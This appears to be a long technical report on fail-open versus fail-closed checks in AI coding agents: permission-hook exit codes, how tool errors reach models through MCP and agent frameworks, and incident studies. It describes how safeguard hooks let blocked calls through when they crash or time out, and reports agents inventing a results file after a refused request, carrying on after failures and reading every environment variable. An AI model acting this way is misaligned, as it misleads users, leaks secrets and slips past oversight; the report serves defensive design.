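Suppose a server bans every visitor from `rival.example`. Someone connects from that company's network, but the reverse lookup returns no name. The server finds no match on its list of banned names, so it lets the visitor in. A server with a list of permitted names would also find no match, but it would refuse the visitor. The visitor may be able to make the lookup return no name, since whoever runs a block of addresses normally decides whether they have names.

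The ban list follows the rule "refuse if denied", and the list of permitted names follows "allow only if approved". Both rules give the same result when the check produces an answer, but when it doesn't, the first rule allows the action and the second refuses it.

SecDim's *Avoid validation with privilege return* (2022) compares an unsafe access check with a corrected one. The unsafe function refuses access only if a check returns "access denied", so any unexpected result grants access. The corrected function grants access only if the check's result is true. That is safe if the check can return only true or false, but in C it would still accept OpenSSL's error value of -1, because C treats any nonzero value as true. The code has to test for the specific value that means approval.

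A public website can't list everyone who may visit, so it may have to use a ban list. It can still require the lookup to return a name that is not on the list. This would also turn away innocent visitors whose addresses have no name, so the operator has to decide whether the ban is worth blocking them.

### Permission hooks for coding agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot edit files and run commands for a developer. Both let the developer add hooks, programs that the harness runs at set points in a session. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, for example to stop the agent from deleting files. The hook reports its decision through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, or by printing a JSON message.

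By Unix convention, an exit code of 0 means success and 1 means a general failure. For hooks, Anthropic and GitHub both reserve 2 for a deliberate refusal, so the harness can distinguish a refusal from a check that could not reach an answer, a distinction OpenSSL's callers failed to make. Designers can therefore choose what happens after a check fails, and the two companies' documentation shows that they chose differently.

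| What the hook does before a tool call | Claude Code, default | Claude Code with `onFailure` set to "block" | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits with 2 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exits with 1 or another code, and prints no JSON | Not blocked (non-blocking error) | Blocked | Blocked |
| Crashes | Not blocked (non-blocking error) | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exceeds its time limit | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
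| Exits with 0 but prints invalid JSON | Not blocked (non-blocking error) | Blocked | Not blocked |

"Not blocked" means the call continues to the product's ordinary permission rules, which may still refuse it or ask the user. The same happens when a hook exits with 0 and prints nothing, because, in Anthropic's words, "staying silent doesn't approve" the call.

The table covers hooks that run a program on the same machine. On Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code can block a tool call after such a hook fails, even with default settings. A hook can also send the check to a web service. If the service is unreachable or returns an error, Copilot lets the tool call continue, and so does Claude Code unless the developer has set `onFailure` to "block".

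The easiest mistake is for a hook script to refuse a call with exit code 1. By default, Claude Code shows the developer an error notice and lets the call go ahead, while Copilot blocks it. Copilot's command-line version also reads hooks from Claude Code's settings files in a repository, so the same file can fail open in Claude Code and closed in Copilot. *Hooks*, the documentation for the coding agent Cursor, describes a default like Claude Code's, in which exit code 2 blocks the action and any other failure lets it proceed. Cursor's `failClosed` option instead blocks the action after a crash, timeout or invalid JSON.

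### Writing a hook that fails closed

These rules follow from the documented behaviour:

1. Refuse with exit code 2. In Claude Code and Copilot, this overrides any approval that the hook has also printed.
2. Turn on the failure option where there is one. In Claude Code, this is `onFailure`, which requires version 2.1.295 or later, and in Cursor it is `failClosed`.
3. Catch errors inside the script and exit with 2. A script that catches an error, prints nothing and exits with 0 looks like one that found no problem, and neither option can correct that.
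4. Pass on the check's own exit code. If the script runs the check and then writes a log entry, the script normally exits with the result of the logging, and a refusal becomes 0.
5. Give the check a shorter time limit than the harness allows, and refuse when time runs out. Copilot's default limit is 30 seconds, and it never blocks a call because of a timeout.
6. Break the hook on purpose before relying on it. Anthropic suggests leaving the script file missing and asking the agent to run a harmless command, which Claude Code should then block.

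An exit code is a safer way to refuse a command than printed JSON, because a script can easily produce invalid JSON. *beforeShellExecution hook*, a report on Cursor's forum, describes a hook that refused to let the agent publish code. The hook copied the agent's command into its printed refusal. When the command contained quotation marks or line breaks, the JSON became invalid, and Cursor ran the command the hook had refused. The person who replied agreed that failing open is "the wrong default" for security hooks.

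Claude Code's `onFailure` option would not catch every broken message. Output that starts with an opening brace but doesn't end with a closing one counts as plain text, which is not a failure, so the call would continue if a script printed only half of its refusal and exited with 0.

A failure option also does nothing if the harness never starts the hook. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user reports that an August 2026 version of Cursor's command-line tool ignored their hooks on Windows. The agent read files in a folder the hooks were meant to protect, even though the user had set `failClosed` on three of them. This is one user's account, but it is a good reason to repeat the test after each update. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's permission rules over hooks for hard limits, because the filter that selects which commands a hook sees is only "best-effort".

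### The case for failing open

The argument for failing open is availability. Vaughan (2026), in *Hook Gotchas*, describes the reasoning behind the behaviour of OpenAI's Codex CLI, which also runs the tool call when a hook exits with 1. It assumes that a developer would prefer a working agent with a broken hook to an agent that can do nothing. Wullems (2026), in *github copilot cli tips tricks part 4*, makes a similar argument about Copilot and adds that developers must then monitor hooks for failures. (GitHub's current documentation has Copilot block the call after a crash.)

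Failing closed can block legitimate actions. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a user reports that a May 2026 version of Cursor began to treat a hook's null response as invalid and block the action, though earlier versions had treated null as permission. The user called Cursor "unusable", and the reply confirmed that the change was a bug.

Failing open is easy to defend for a hook that protects nothing, such as one that records tool calls for statistics. It is also reasonable where the ordinary permission rules would still require a person's approval for anything dangerous, although people who rely on the hook may have relaxed those rules.

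For some hooks, blocking does more harm than allowing. Claude Code can run a hook when the agent is about to finish, and a refusal sends the agent back to work. If the hook can't start, the agent has no way to satisfy it, so `onFailure` has no effect on these hooks. Exit code 2 is ambiguous here too, because a hook may exit with 2 when a file is missing. If one of these hooks exits with 2 and prints only an error message about a missing file, Claude Code treats the result as a failure rather than a refusal.

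The availability argument depends on failures being unrelated to the request. They were related in OpenSSL, where an attacker could cause the error by sending a malformed signature, and for the Cursor user whose hook failed because of the text of the command it was checking. If the content of a request can make the check fail, failing open lets through some of the requests that the check is meant to stop.

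GitHub justifies Copilot's rule on timeouts by saying that a slow or unreachable hook "must not silently block tool calls or work". It applies the rule even to hooks that an administrator installed as policy. But a block need not be silent. When Claude Code blocks a call because a hook timed out, it reports the timeout and the hook's name in an error message.

The rule is hardest to defend for Copilot's cloud version, which grants the agent every tool permission in advance. If a hook times out there, the call goes ahead without a permission prompt, although the agent still runs in a sandbox with restricted network access. A hook can also return "ask", which normally refers the decision to the user. With no user present in the cloud version, Copilot treats "ask" as a refusal, yet it allows the call after a timeout, which provides even less reason to do so.

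## How a tool's failure reaches an AI agent

A tool can report a failure to an agent's harness separately from ordinary results, with an exception or an error flag, but the harness can only report it to the model as text. The model receives that text in the same stream as ordinary results, so it has to interpret whether a 0 means "error" or "account 0". The Model Context Protocol, a standard for agent tools, recommends but does not require that harnesses pass tools' errors on to the model. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a model's next action also depends on where in the conversation the error appears.

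### From the tool's code to the next call

Suppose the pay office replaces its one-line program with an agent that has `find_account` and `share_file` as tools. The clerk asks it to share the pay review with "Anne Thompson", misspelling Thomson as before. The model writes a call to `find_account`, and the harness runs it. The result passes through several steps before the model writes its next call, and each step can remove the indication that the lookup failed.

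| Step | What should carry the failure | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's code searches the directory | An exception or a failure value | The code catches the exception and returns 0 |
| A wrapper turns the outcome into a message | An error flag | The wrapper labels every returned value a success |
| The harness receives the message | The flag, beside the text | The harness keeps only the text |
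| The harness adds the result to the conversation | Words such as "no such account" | The text is a bare number, or empty |
| The model writes the next call | A decision to stop, ask or try again | The model copies the value or makes one up |

The harness or the tool can then check the new call against the tool's input schema, which describes the arguments the tool accepts. This check usually covers a value's type but not its origin, so it treats a 0 from a failed lookup the same as a 0 that the clerk asked for.

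A tool's code may receive data that already lacks any sign of failure. In *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026) describe web services that return a success status code with a text such as "Service under maintenance", which agents often mistake for the answer. IBM's toolkit adds a step in which a language model reads each result and judges whether the call achieved its purpose. On a set of database questions, this step nearly doubled one measure of the agent's success.

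### Errors in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the messages between an agent and the programs that supply its tools. A supplying program is a server, and the part of the harness that communicates with it is a client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the revision of 28 July 2026, gives a server two ways to report an error:

- A protocol error replaces the result altogether. It is for an unknown tool, a malformed request or a fault in the server.
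- A tool execution error is an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true and a text that explains the problem. It is for failed API calls, invalid arguments and broken business rules.

Whether a failure should be reported as a tool execution error depends on whether the model can correct it. A model can correct a date in the wrong format, but it can rarely repair a malformed request. `find_account` should therefore report an unknown name as a tool execution error.

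| Strength | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Validate all inputs, control access, and return structured data that matches the tool's output schema | Distrust a tool's notes on its own behaviour unless the server is trusted |
| Should | Also return structured data as text, for older clients | Pass tool execution errors to the model, validate results before the model gets them, ask the user before sensitive operations, show the user a call's inputs, set time limits and keep a log |
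| May | | Pass protocol errors to the model |

In standards like this one, "should" marks a recommendation, so a client that withholds tool errors from its model can still conform. Following the recommendation to show the user a call's inputs might have saved the pay review, but only if the clerk knew what `account: 0` meant.

Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to MCP's TypeScript library, says that the model never sees a protocol error. A tool built with this library can hardly produce one, because the library catches nearly every exception in the tool's code and turns it into a result with `isError` set and the exception's message as the text.

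The flag covers only failures that the tool's author recognised. A result without the flag counts as a success, and several of the specification's examples omit it. If `find_account` catches its own exception and returns 0, the server sends 0 as a successful result. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of MCP servers in which typed fields flagged 18 of 21 induced failures but never included a cause or a repair.

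### What an output schema can catch

An MCP tool can also return structured content, which is data that programs can read easily, and declare an output schema for it. If the schema for `find_account` requires the account number to be an integer, it rules out null or an apology but still allows 0 unless the schema specifically excludes it. Since the July 2026 revision, structured content can be any value, including a lone number or null, so a tool can return 0 without a field name to indicate what the number is.

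The TypeScript library skips the schema check on results flagged as errors, which is sensible because a failed lookup has no account number to check. But a harness that ignores the flag and reads the structured content gets a value the library has not checked.

Harnesses also differ in what they do with each part of a result. According to Strands Agents, the framework keeps `isError` as a field of its own result, where ordinary code can test it. Agno's *structured content* explains that when a result contains text, the model sees only the text, and the structured data stays in a separate record for the developer's code. If a tool put its error message only in the structured data, with harmless text beside it, a model running in Agno would not see the failure.

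### How frameworks turn an exception into a message

Agent frameworks are libraries that supply most of a harness. LangChain's *ToolErrorMiddleware* describes a component that turns exceptions selected by the developer into messages for the model. Any other exception stops the run. Woo and colleagues surveyed the handlers in other frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK.

| Software | What happens to an exception in a tool | What the model reads |
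|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript library | It becomes a result with `isError` set | The exception's message |
| LangChain, with this component | It stops the run, unless the developer's handler returns a text | The handler's text, if there is one |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | It goes to a function that the developer can replace | By default, a text that starts "An error occurred while running the tool" |

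Stopping the run is the safest way to prevent misuse of authority, because no later call can misuse the result. But it is inconvenient, since one misspelt name would end the clerk's task. LangChain stops the run except for invalid arguments, which it reports to the model before the tool runs. Google's Agent Development Kit offers a plugin that instead retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance for each attempt. Woo and colleagues found no controlled test of any of these handlers as of October 2026.

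LangChain recommends that handlers name the type of exception rather than pass on its message, because the message may contain internal details. A message can also look like a valid result. In Python, looking up a missing key in a dictionary raises a `KeyError` whose message is just the key. Suppose a tool finds accounts by badge number, and nobody has badge 2210. The tool reports the failure out of band by raising the exception, as good practice recommends, but a handler that passes on only the message gives the model the text "2210" where an account number should be. If someone has account 2210, `share_file` will accept it.

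### When the error becomes text

Until the harness adds the result to the conversation, ordinary code can keep errors separate from data by testing `isError` and refusing to continue, much as a compiler rejects code that treats a result type as an account. The model has no separate channel for errors. Woo and colleagues write that the failure "reaches the model only as text". A model's supplier could mark flagged results distinctively and train the model to notice the mark, but the mark would still be text, and nothing would force the model to act on it.

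OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* says that a tool's result should typically be a string in any format, including an error code, and that "the model will interpret that string as needed". If `find_account` returns the string "0", the format does not show whether that is an error code or an account number. The tool's description may help, and a capable model may judge that 0 is an unlikely account number. Because the programmer did not write a test for the error code, detecting the failure depends on the model's interpretation.

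Here is what `share_file` would receive if the model copied each kind of result into its next call:

| How `find_account` reports the failure | What the model reads | If the model copies it into `share_file` |
|---|---|---|
| Exception, turned into a message | "Error: no account for Anne Thompson" | The tool rejects it, because a sentence is not an account number |
| Result with `isError` set | "No account for Anne Thompson. Similar: Anne Thomson, 5127" | The tool rejects the sentence but accepts 5127 |
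| Null | "null" | The tool rejects it if it requires an account, and accepts it if the account is optional |
| Bare 0 | "0" | The tool accepts it and shares the pay review with 4,000 people |

An error message in words is useful even if the model doesn't understand it and passes it to another tool as an account number, because a sentence has the wrong type. If that tool takes account names instead, a sentence is valid input, and the tool has to check whether the account exists.

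Returning null on failure can be risky because another tool may read the null as an omitted argument. OpenAI recommends strict mode, which makes the arguments a model writes match the tool's schema. Strict mode requires every argument to be present, so a developer makes an argument optional by also allowing null, and the model normally passes null to leave it out. If `share_file` treats a missing account as "no restriction", passing it the null from a failed lookup shares the file as widely as passing 0 would.

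The helpful message in the second row also has a drawback. The guide to MCP's TypeScript library advises authors to put a recovery hint in the error text. Its example lists the existing identifiers so that the model can retry with one of them. This is harmless when the tool reads notes, but with a staff directory, the model would be choosing among real people. Account 5127 happens to be the right one, but if the directory also held an Anna Thompson, the model might pick her.

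MCP's advice on handles, such as the identifier of a shopping basket, addresses part of this. The Model Context Protocol specification makes the model responsible for carrying a handle from one call to the next, and describes a handle as a name rather than a capability when the server identifies its callers. The server should therefore check on every call that the caller may use that handle. (The clerk in the pay office would pass this check.)

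### The same error delivered in different ways

Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but none of the leading closed models. Each error in their experiments had one correct next action. The model should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the value after an error that names a wrong one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent failure, such as a denied permission.

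The first experiment used 60 invented tasks with six tools that only read data, such as flight times or parcel locations. The researchers either left the error in the tool's result or removed the failed call and described it in a note at the end of the user's message. They tried each version with and without a sentence of guidance, such as a statement that retrying should work. The table shows how often three of the models took the correct next action.

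| Model | Kind of failure | Error in the tool's result | The same, with guidance | Note in the user's message, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Temporary | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Permanent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Temporary | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Permanent | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Temporary | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Permanent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

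A compiled program that tests for -1 behaves the same way wherever the value came from. But Qwen3-8B repeated a failed call 8% of the time with guidance in one position and every time with the same guidance in the other. Llama-3.1-8B clearly used the content of the errors, supplying the corrected value in 98% of cases where the error named one, but it almost never stopped after a permanent failure.

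When the note was in the user's message, Llama-3.1-8B stopped in none of 60 conversations, even when the note ended "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 when the instruction came in a new user message after the failed call. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time when the error was left in the tool's result, 2% when the failed call was removed and a note was put in the user's message, and 100% when the call was kept and the note came in a new message.

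The researchers then built the new-message version into the software that runs the model, which has to classify each failure from the wording of the error. On ToolMaze, a public benchmark with deliberate tool failures, the software gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of the explicit errors and wrong guidance for 3.9%. Success on those errors still rose by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. Software given the exact kind of each failure raised success by a further 17 to 19 points, which gives some idea of how much is lost when a known cause is reported only as text. On a second benchmark, neither approach made a measurable difference.

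Models tend to give more weight to a user's messages than to a tool's output, so moving an error into a user message would also give more authority to any instructions in the error text. The researchers name this risk but did not test it.

The first two experiments used only errors that described the failure in words, and a bare 0 gives a model much less to interpret. (A later section covers how often agents miss failures that come without an error message.)

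### How often users report such faults

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest count in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. They looked for bugs that appear only when a model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. They started with 32,373 reports and requests from users of four projects, the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. They then read the 3,037 that described bugs involving a model call and had drawn enough discussion to analyse, and found 255 (8.4%) of this type.

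The 8.4% is a poor guide to how common the hazard is, because it could be too high or too low. It includes problems other than failed tool calls, such as one of the 255 cases in which a Codex sub-agent ignored its assigned task and began starting sub-agents of its own. It may also miss failures, because many of the bugs were silent errors, and a user who gets a plausible wrong result has no reason to report it.

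These bugs do not show up when a developer inspects the harness or the model alone. Chen and colleagues found that users often asked for safeguards in the harness, while developers sometimes blamed the model. For failed tool calls, the users have the stronger case, because the harness may hold an error flag that the model never receives.

### Where an agent is safer, and where it is not

An agent can handle a failure that no programmer foresaw. The pay office's old program passed on the 0, but an agent that receives "no account for Anne Thompson" can prompt the clerk to check the spelling. In the first experiment by Woo and colleagues, seven of the eight models tested always stopped when the tool's result contained a permanent error.

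But an agent may also invent data it failed to get. In the same study, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service and write the results to a file. In one version of the task, the service refused every request and replied that a token was required. Without the added guidance, the agent still wrote a results file in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another, and the contents could only have been made up. With the guidance, it reported the problem and wrote no file in all 12 runs, though both sets of runs are small.

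This changes the conditions set out in the first section. A compiled program that ignores a failure passes on the failure value s, so keeping s out of D, the next call's accepted inputs, prevents the hazard. A model, however, can write any value in D, whatever the failed call returned. Suppose `find_account` raises an exception and `share_file` still reserves 0 for "everyone". No failure value collides with an accepted input, but the model's context probably includes the tool description saying that 0 means everyone. The model could reason that "everyone" must include Anne Thompson and pass 0, with the same outcome as in the old program.

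Such a choice is also harder to find by testing. The old program treated every misspelt name the same way, so testing one would have exposed the fault. A model's responses can vary between runs, so an agent may ask about the spelling in every test but choose a number in a real pay review.

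## Agent incidents that began with a failed, missing or placeholder value

In three documented incidents, an AI agent or its software mishandled a failed, missing or placeholder value. The open-source agent OpenClaw sent Google a placeholder as an access key. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI tried to move a user's files into a folder that reportedly didn't exist, and the files disappeared. A coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file read out all the computer's environment variables, including live passwords. None of these agents gained authority by passing on a failure value, and no such case appears in the sources read. The source code of ai-memory, a library that stores information for agents, shows how such a case could arise and how a developer can guard against it.

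### OpenClaw's placeholder key

OpenClaw can use models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud AI service. A program can identify itself to Vertex AI with an API key, a secret string that gives access to whoever holds it, or with Application Default Credentials, which Google's software finds on the machine.

In *When a Sentinel Value Becomes a Real API Key*, Wu Long traces the fault to a function that looks for an API key. If the machine had default credentials, the function returned the text `<authenticated>` to indicate that they existed. The code that called the function treated any non-empty value as a key and used the default credentials only if it received nothing. It therefore sent the placeholder to Google as a key, and Google rejected it.

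As in a collision, a value with a special meaning in one function became ordinary data in the next. This was not strictly a collision, though, because the placeholder indicated success. In the notation of the first section, D is the set of keys that Google accepts. The placeholder is not in D, so the first condition fails. API keys are long and hard to guess, so a word that a programmer picks as a marker will practically never match one, but account numbers don't offer this protection.

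Google's check failed closed and refused the request, but OpenClaw then moved to the next model on its fallback list and gave the user an answer without showing an error. If that model belonged to another company, the user's data would have gone there too, which matters to anyone who chose Google for contractual reasons.

The fault appeared only in isolated sessions, such as scheduled jobs, which have a different environment from the main session. A developer testing the same model in the main session could therefore have missed it. The person who reported the bug worked around it by removing Google's Vertex models from the scheduled jobs.

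Wu Long advises programmers to return null or undefined instead of a placeholder string. That would work here, because the receiving code uses the default credentials when the key is missing, as the user intended. It is less reliable as a general rule, since an undefined value can remove a database filter. A separate type for each of the function's three outcomes (a key, other credentials or nothing) would prevent the confusion.

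The evidence for the bug is second-hand but consistent. Wu Long describes one report sent to OpenClaw's developers, number 52476. SynapseAI's *google-vertex provider* and *google-vertex provider broken with ADC auth*, both from a site that collects fixes for agent errors, summarise two other reports about the same placeholder. Only Wu Long describes the silent switch to another model.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

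In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, asked Gemini CLI to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. According to WinBuzzer's account in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly reported that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.

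Gupta's explanation of the loss depends on a command whose last argument has two meanings. If the argument names an existing folder, the command moves a file into it. If nothing has that name, the command gives the name to the file. Suppose an agent moves three files, one at a time, to a folder called `archive` that doesn't exist:

| File to move | Intended result | Result without the folder |
|---|---|---|
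| `notes.txt` | The notes are in the folder | The notes become a file called `archive` |
| `plan.txt` | The plan joins them | The plan replaces the notes |
| `budget.txt` | The budget joins them | The budget replaces the plan |

Only the budget remains, under the name `archive`. On this account, no failure value passes from one call to the next. The agent writes the folder's name itself, as it would if the folder existed. The failure changes how the second command interprets that name, so checking the argument alone would not reveal the problem.

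Ending the name with a slash removes the second meaning. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, a commenter called fireattack showed that Windows then reports that it cannot find the path, but added that nobody can ensure a model will write the slash. A separate tool that only moves files into existing folders would not depend on the slash.

It is doubtful, however, that Gupta's files disappeared this way. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and had used AI to help with the analysis. Several commenters disputed it:

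- gerdesj read the Microsoft page that Gupta cited and found no description of the behaviour.
- layer8 wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name.
- llm_nerd wrote that Windows instead creates the missing folder.
- clippyplz pointed out that overwriting should have left one last file with the folder's name, and that the session's output showed none.

The second and third claims contradict each other, but the files would have survived in either case. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, the moves overwrote all but one file. The entry lists only one news report and links to what it calls a purported record of the whole session. The loss is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

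The agent's own explanation adds little, because its statement that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" was a guess made after the event. By its own account, it could not search outside the project folder, so it could not check where the files had gone. Another commenter, chowells, argued that a model asked to explain its actions only imitates how a person might answer. gpm replied that a model can at least reread the session's record, which may contain more than the user can see.

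The harness may have caused the original error by not telling the model, before it wrote its next command, that the previous one had failed. gpm had seen coding tools in which the model did not know whether a terminal command had failed. The harm was limited because Gupta was working in a separate test folder, whereas the Steam user lost his backups as well.

### Two losses that may involve empty text

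A user's report on Cursor's forum, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, describes a simple renaming task that went wrong. The title indicates that the agent's script used a feature of the bash shell but ran in zsh, another shell. When a pattern matches, bash stores the matched text in a variable that zsh does not fill by default. If the script built the new file names from that variable, many files would have received the same name, and each would have overwritten the one before.

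That cause is inferred from the title, but if it is right, the loss was similar to Steam's, in which an empty value also produced a valid path. The user complained that the agent had not checked for duplicate names or counted the files. Checking for duplicates beforehand would have prevented the overwriting, while counting the files afterwards would only have revealed it. The user found no local snapshots to restore from. Someone replied on the forum to apologise and suggest places to look for copies, and did not dispute the account.

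The second report, _Z11's *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, concerns Google's coding tool. _Z11 asks that the agent read each file completely before opening it for writing, which suggests that the script opened each file for writing first. In Python, opening a file in the ordinary write mode empties it immediately. If the script then reads the file, it gets an empty string, just as it would from a file that had always been empty, and it edits that string and saves the result.

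This would be the semipredicate problem with a file's contents instead of a number. The script could detect it by comparing the file's size before and after. _Z11 wanted the agent to stop when many files suddenly shrank. The report is weak evidence because the person who replied on Google's forum could not reproduce the problem.

### A missing file and every environment variable

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, covers an incident reported by the security vendor NordLayer. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file. It then read out all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords.

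Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to each program when it starts. Developers use them for harmless settings, such as the user's language, but also for passwords and access tokens. Suppose an agent needs the address of a test database, and the file that should contain it is missing. If the agent lists every environment variable, it may find the address, but it also gets the password for the payment system. The harness adds the whole list to the conversation and, if the model runs on a supplier's servers, sends the list to those servers.

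Better error values would not have helped here. The error could already have been clear, and the problem was that the agent responded by replacing a request for one file with a request for everything. The agent chose the wider request itself, whereas in the invoice example a database library removed the restriction when a value was missing.

The agent gained no new permissions, since a program can normally read its own environment variables. But in the first section's notation, I contains at most the settings needed for the review, and the agent read far more. A developer can limit this by starting the agent with only the variables it needs.

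The agent in the study by Woo and colleagues invented data after a request was refused, and the assistant in NordLayer's report found real data but took too much of it. Both carried on when they should have reported the problem. Commenters on Gupta's case had seen agents do the same. One, nojs, became nervous whenever Claude announced a "different approach", because this usually meant that something critical had made the task impossible. Another, syndeo, had told the agent to ask before taking an alternative path and thought this helped. Neither commenter had measured this.

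NordLayer's account warrants some caution because the company has a commercial interest in reports of careless agents. Udinmwen's headline relies on the agent's admission that it leaked secrets, which, as with Gemini CLI, is weaker evidence than a log of the commands and their output. The behaviour is still plausible, since listing all the variables takes one short command and is an ordinary way to look for a missing setting.

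### Reserved names in ai-memory

There is no known case in which a failure value gave an agent authority, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because people are more likely to notice missing files than a call that reached more records than it should have. Such a call is especially easy to miss if it also did what they asked, as in the pay-office example.

ai-memory has the ingredients for such a case. The library stores records for different agents and checks who owns a record before it lets a caller act on it. Some internal tasks need access to everyone's records, so the ownership checks exempt callers with certain reserved names. AlphaOne's *sentinels.rs* (2026), the source file that defines these names, includes "daemon" for the library's background process and "system" for older internal work. An outside caller who could use one of these names would bypass the checks.

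The library therefore keeps a list of names that it refuses from outside callers. It also has a separate name, "anonymous:invalid", for a caller whose name it could not process. The ownership checks treat this caller as the owner of nothing. If an outside caller asks to change someone else's record, the result depends on the name:

| Name the caller sends | Name the library uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
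| A valid name of its own | That name | Refused, because it does not own the record |
| A malformed name | "anonymous:invalid" | Refused, because this name owns nothing |
| "daemon" | None, because the name is on the rejection list | Refused |
| "daemon", if the list omitted it | "daemon" | Allowed wherever the check exempts that name |

The second row shows the protection that polkit lacked when its failed lookup produced root's user ID. It works only if nobody stores a record under "anonymous:invalid". If somebody did, every caller with a malformed name would appear to own that record. AlphaOne's comments forbid such a match, but the test in this file doesn't check for one. The library avoids the problem for anonymous web requests by making a new name for each request.

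The developers define each reserved name once and use that definition throughout the code. They explain in comments that a one-character difference between two copies could silently change who gets access. For example, if the rejection list contained "deamon", an outside caller could still claim "daemon". The word "daemon" also labels a file that holds a cryptographic key. The developers defined that label separately, so they can change one use without changing the other. Windows cannot easily do the same with the two meanings of -1.

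An automated test checks that nine privileged names are on the rejection list, but it relies on its own handwritten list of those names. If a developer added a tenth privileged name and updated neither list, the test would still pass and an outside caller could claim the new name. Generating both lists from a single table of privileged names would prevent this.

The design still represents privilege as text that an outside caller could write. Two privileged names, "ai:migrate" and "ai:http-internal", start with the prefix the library uses for ordinary AI agents. If internal callers had a separate type that no outside message could produce, the ownership checks would not need to recognise them by name, and a name missing from the rejection list would not give an outside caller privilege.

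## Experiments on whether agents notice failed tool calls

AI agents respond fairly well to a tool error with a clear message, but they often miss a failure that looks like an ordinary result. In experiments from 2026, agents added up half a table as if it were the whole, told users that nobody matched a search the server could not interpret, and repeated wrong counts after a warning from the harness. Withholding a suspect value worked much better than warning about it. These studies measured wrong answers and wrong arguments, but none measured how often an agent passes a failure value to a call that grants authority.

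### One search, four results

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tested commercial web services that agents use as tools. One service finds people by their seniority and the size of their employer. It expects `vp` for a vice president and a comma in a size range, so `51,200` means 51 to 200 employees. The researchers made four calls that differed only in these two arguments, and the server reported success each time.

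| Seniority | Company size | Records found | What the server did |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 | Applied both filters |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 | Matched nothing, because it did not know the term |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 | Ignored the size filter |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 | Applied the seniority filter only |

The third call found exactly as many records as the fourth, which had no size filter, so the server evidently discarded the range with the hyphen. Only 28,417 people meet both conditions, so more than four in five of the 160,884 records do not match. If an agent used them as a mailing list, over 130,000 people would get a message meant for somebody else.

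The unknown term matches nothing, like a comparison with NULL in SQL, while the malformed range matches everything, like an undefined filter in Prisma. A careful reader might question an empty result but would have no reason to doubt a long list of real vice presidents.

Li and colleagues find such failures automatically by comparing a call that has a damaged value with one that has a valid value and one that omits the parameter. If the damaged value gives the same result as no value, the server dropped it. They scored 219 damaged values on services from 27 vendors and set aside those that the servers interpreted correctly. The caller got an error in all 111 cases where a machine-readable schema restricted the parameter. When the restriction appeared only in a sentence in the documentation, 44 of 61 calls failed silently.

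The 111 errors are weak evidence about the vendors, because 110 of them came from a validator that sits in front of every service and rejects calls that violate a schema. Monid runs this validator, and the researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company. The 44 silent failures came from the vendors, since those calls had passed the validator. A validator would have little to check in most web services, since only 15.2% of parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions had any restriction that software could test.

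### What agents made of an empty result

Li and colleagues then gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models from eight families, including Llama-3.3-70B. The documentation for the filter on a person's department gave only one example, "executive", although the server accepted 18 terms. All 88 attempts used a term that the server did not accept. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the schema, none of 89 attempts had this error.

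In 94 runs, the agent ended up with an empty result. It tried another term in 11 of them (12%) and never found one that worked. One agent looking for security staff tried `information_security` and then `security`, but the server's term was `it`. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent wrongly told the user there were no such people, and in 12% it made up a figure. In control runs, where the search returned real records, the models did not claim that nothing existed.

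The 12% is a strict measure of noticing because it includes only models that tried again. Most answers included some caution, so other models may have suspected a problem without trying again. The user would then still have to work out what had happened, with less information than the agent had.

After two failed attempts with `engineering`, one agent tried to recover by removing the department filter and received 42,619,384 unfiltered records. It then tried another term. Unlike a database library that drops a missing value, the agent removed the restriction deliberately. If the next call had deleted records or sent messages, this attempt at recovery could have caused the hazard by itself.

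Another service's documentation described a car's condition as "used or new", though the server also accepted a term for certified pre-owned cars. When a task required certified cars, all 23 calls searched for used ones and returned plausible results. No call failed, so a check for failure values would not have caught this mistake.

### Where the information disappears

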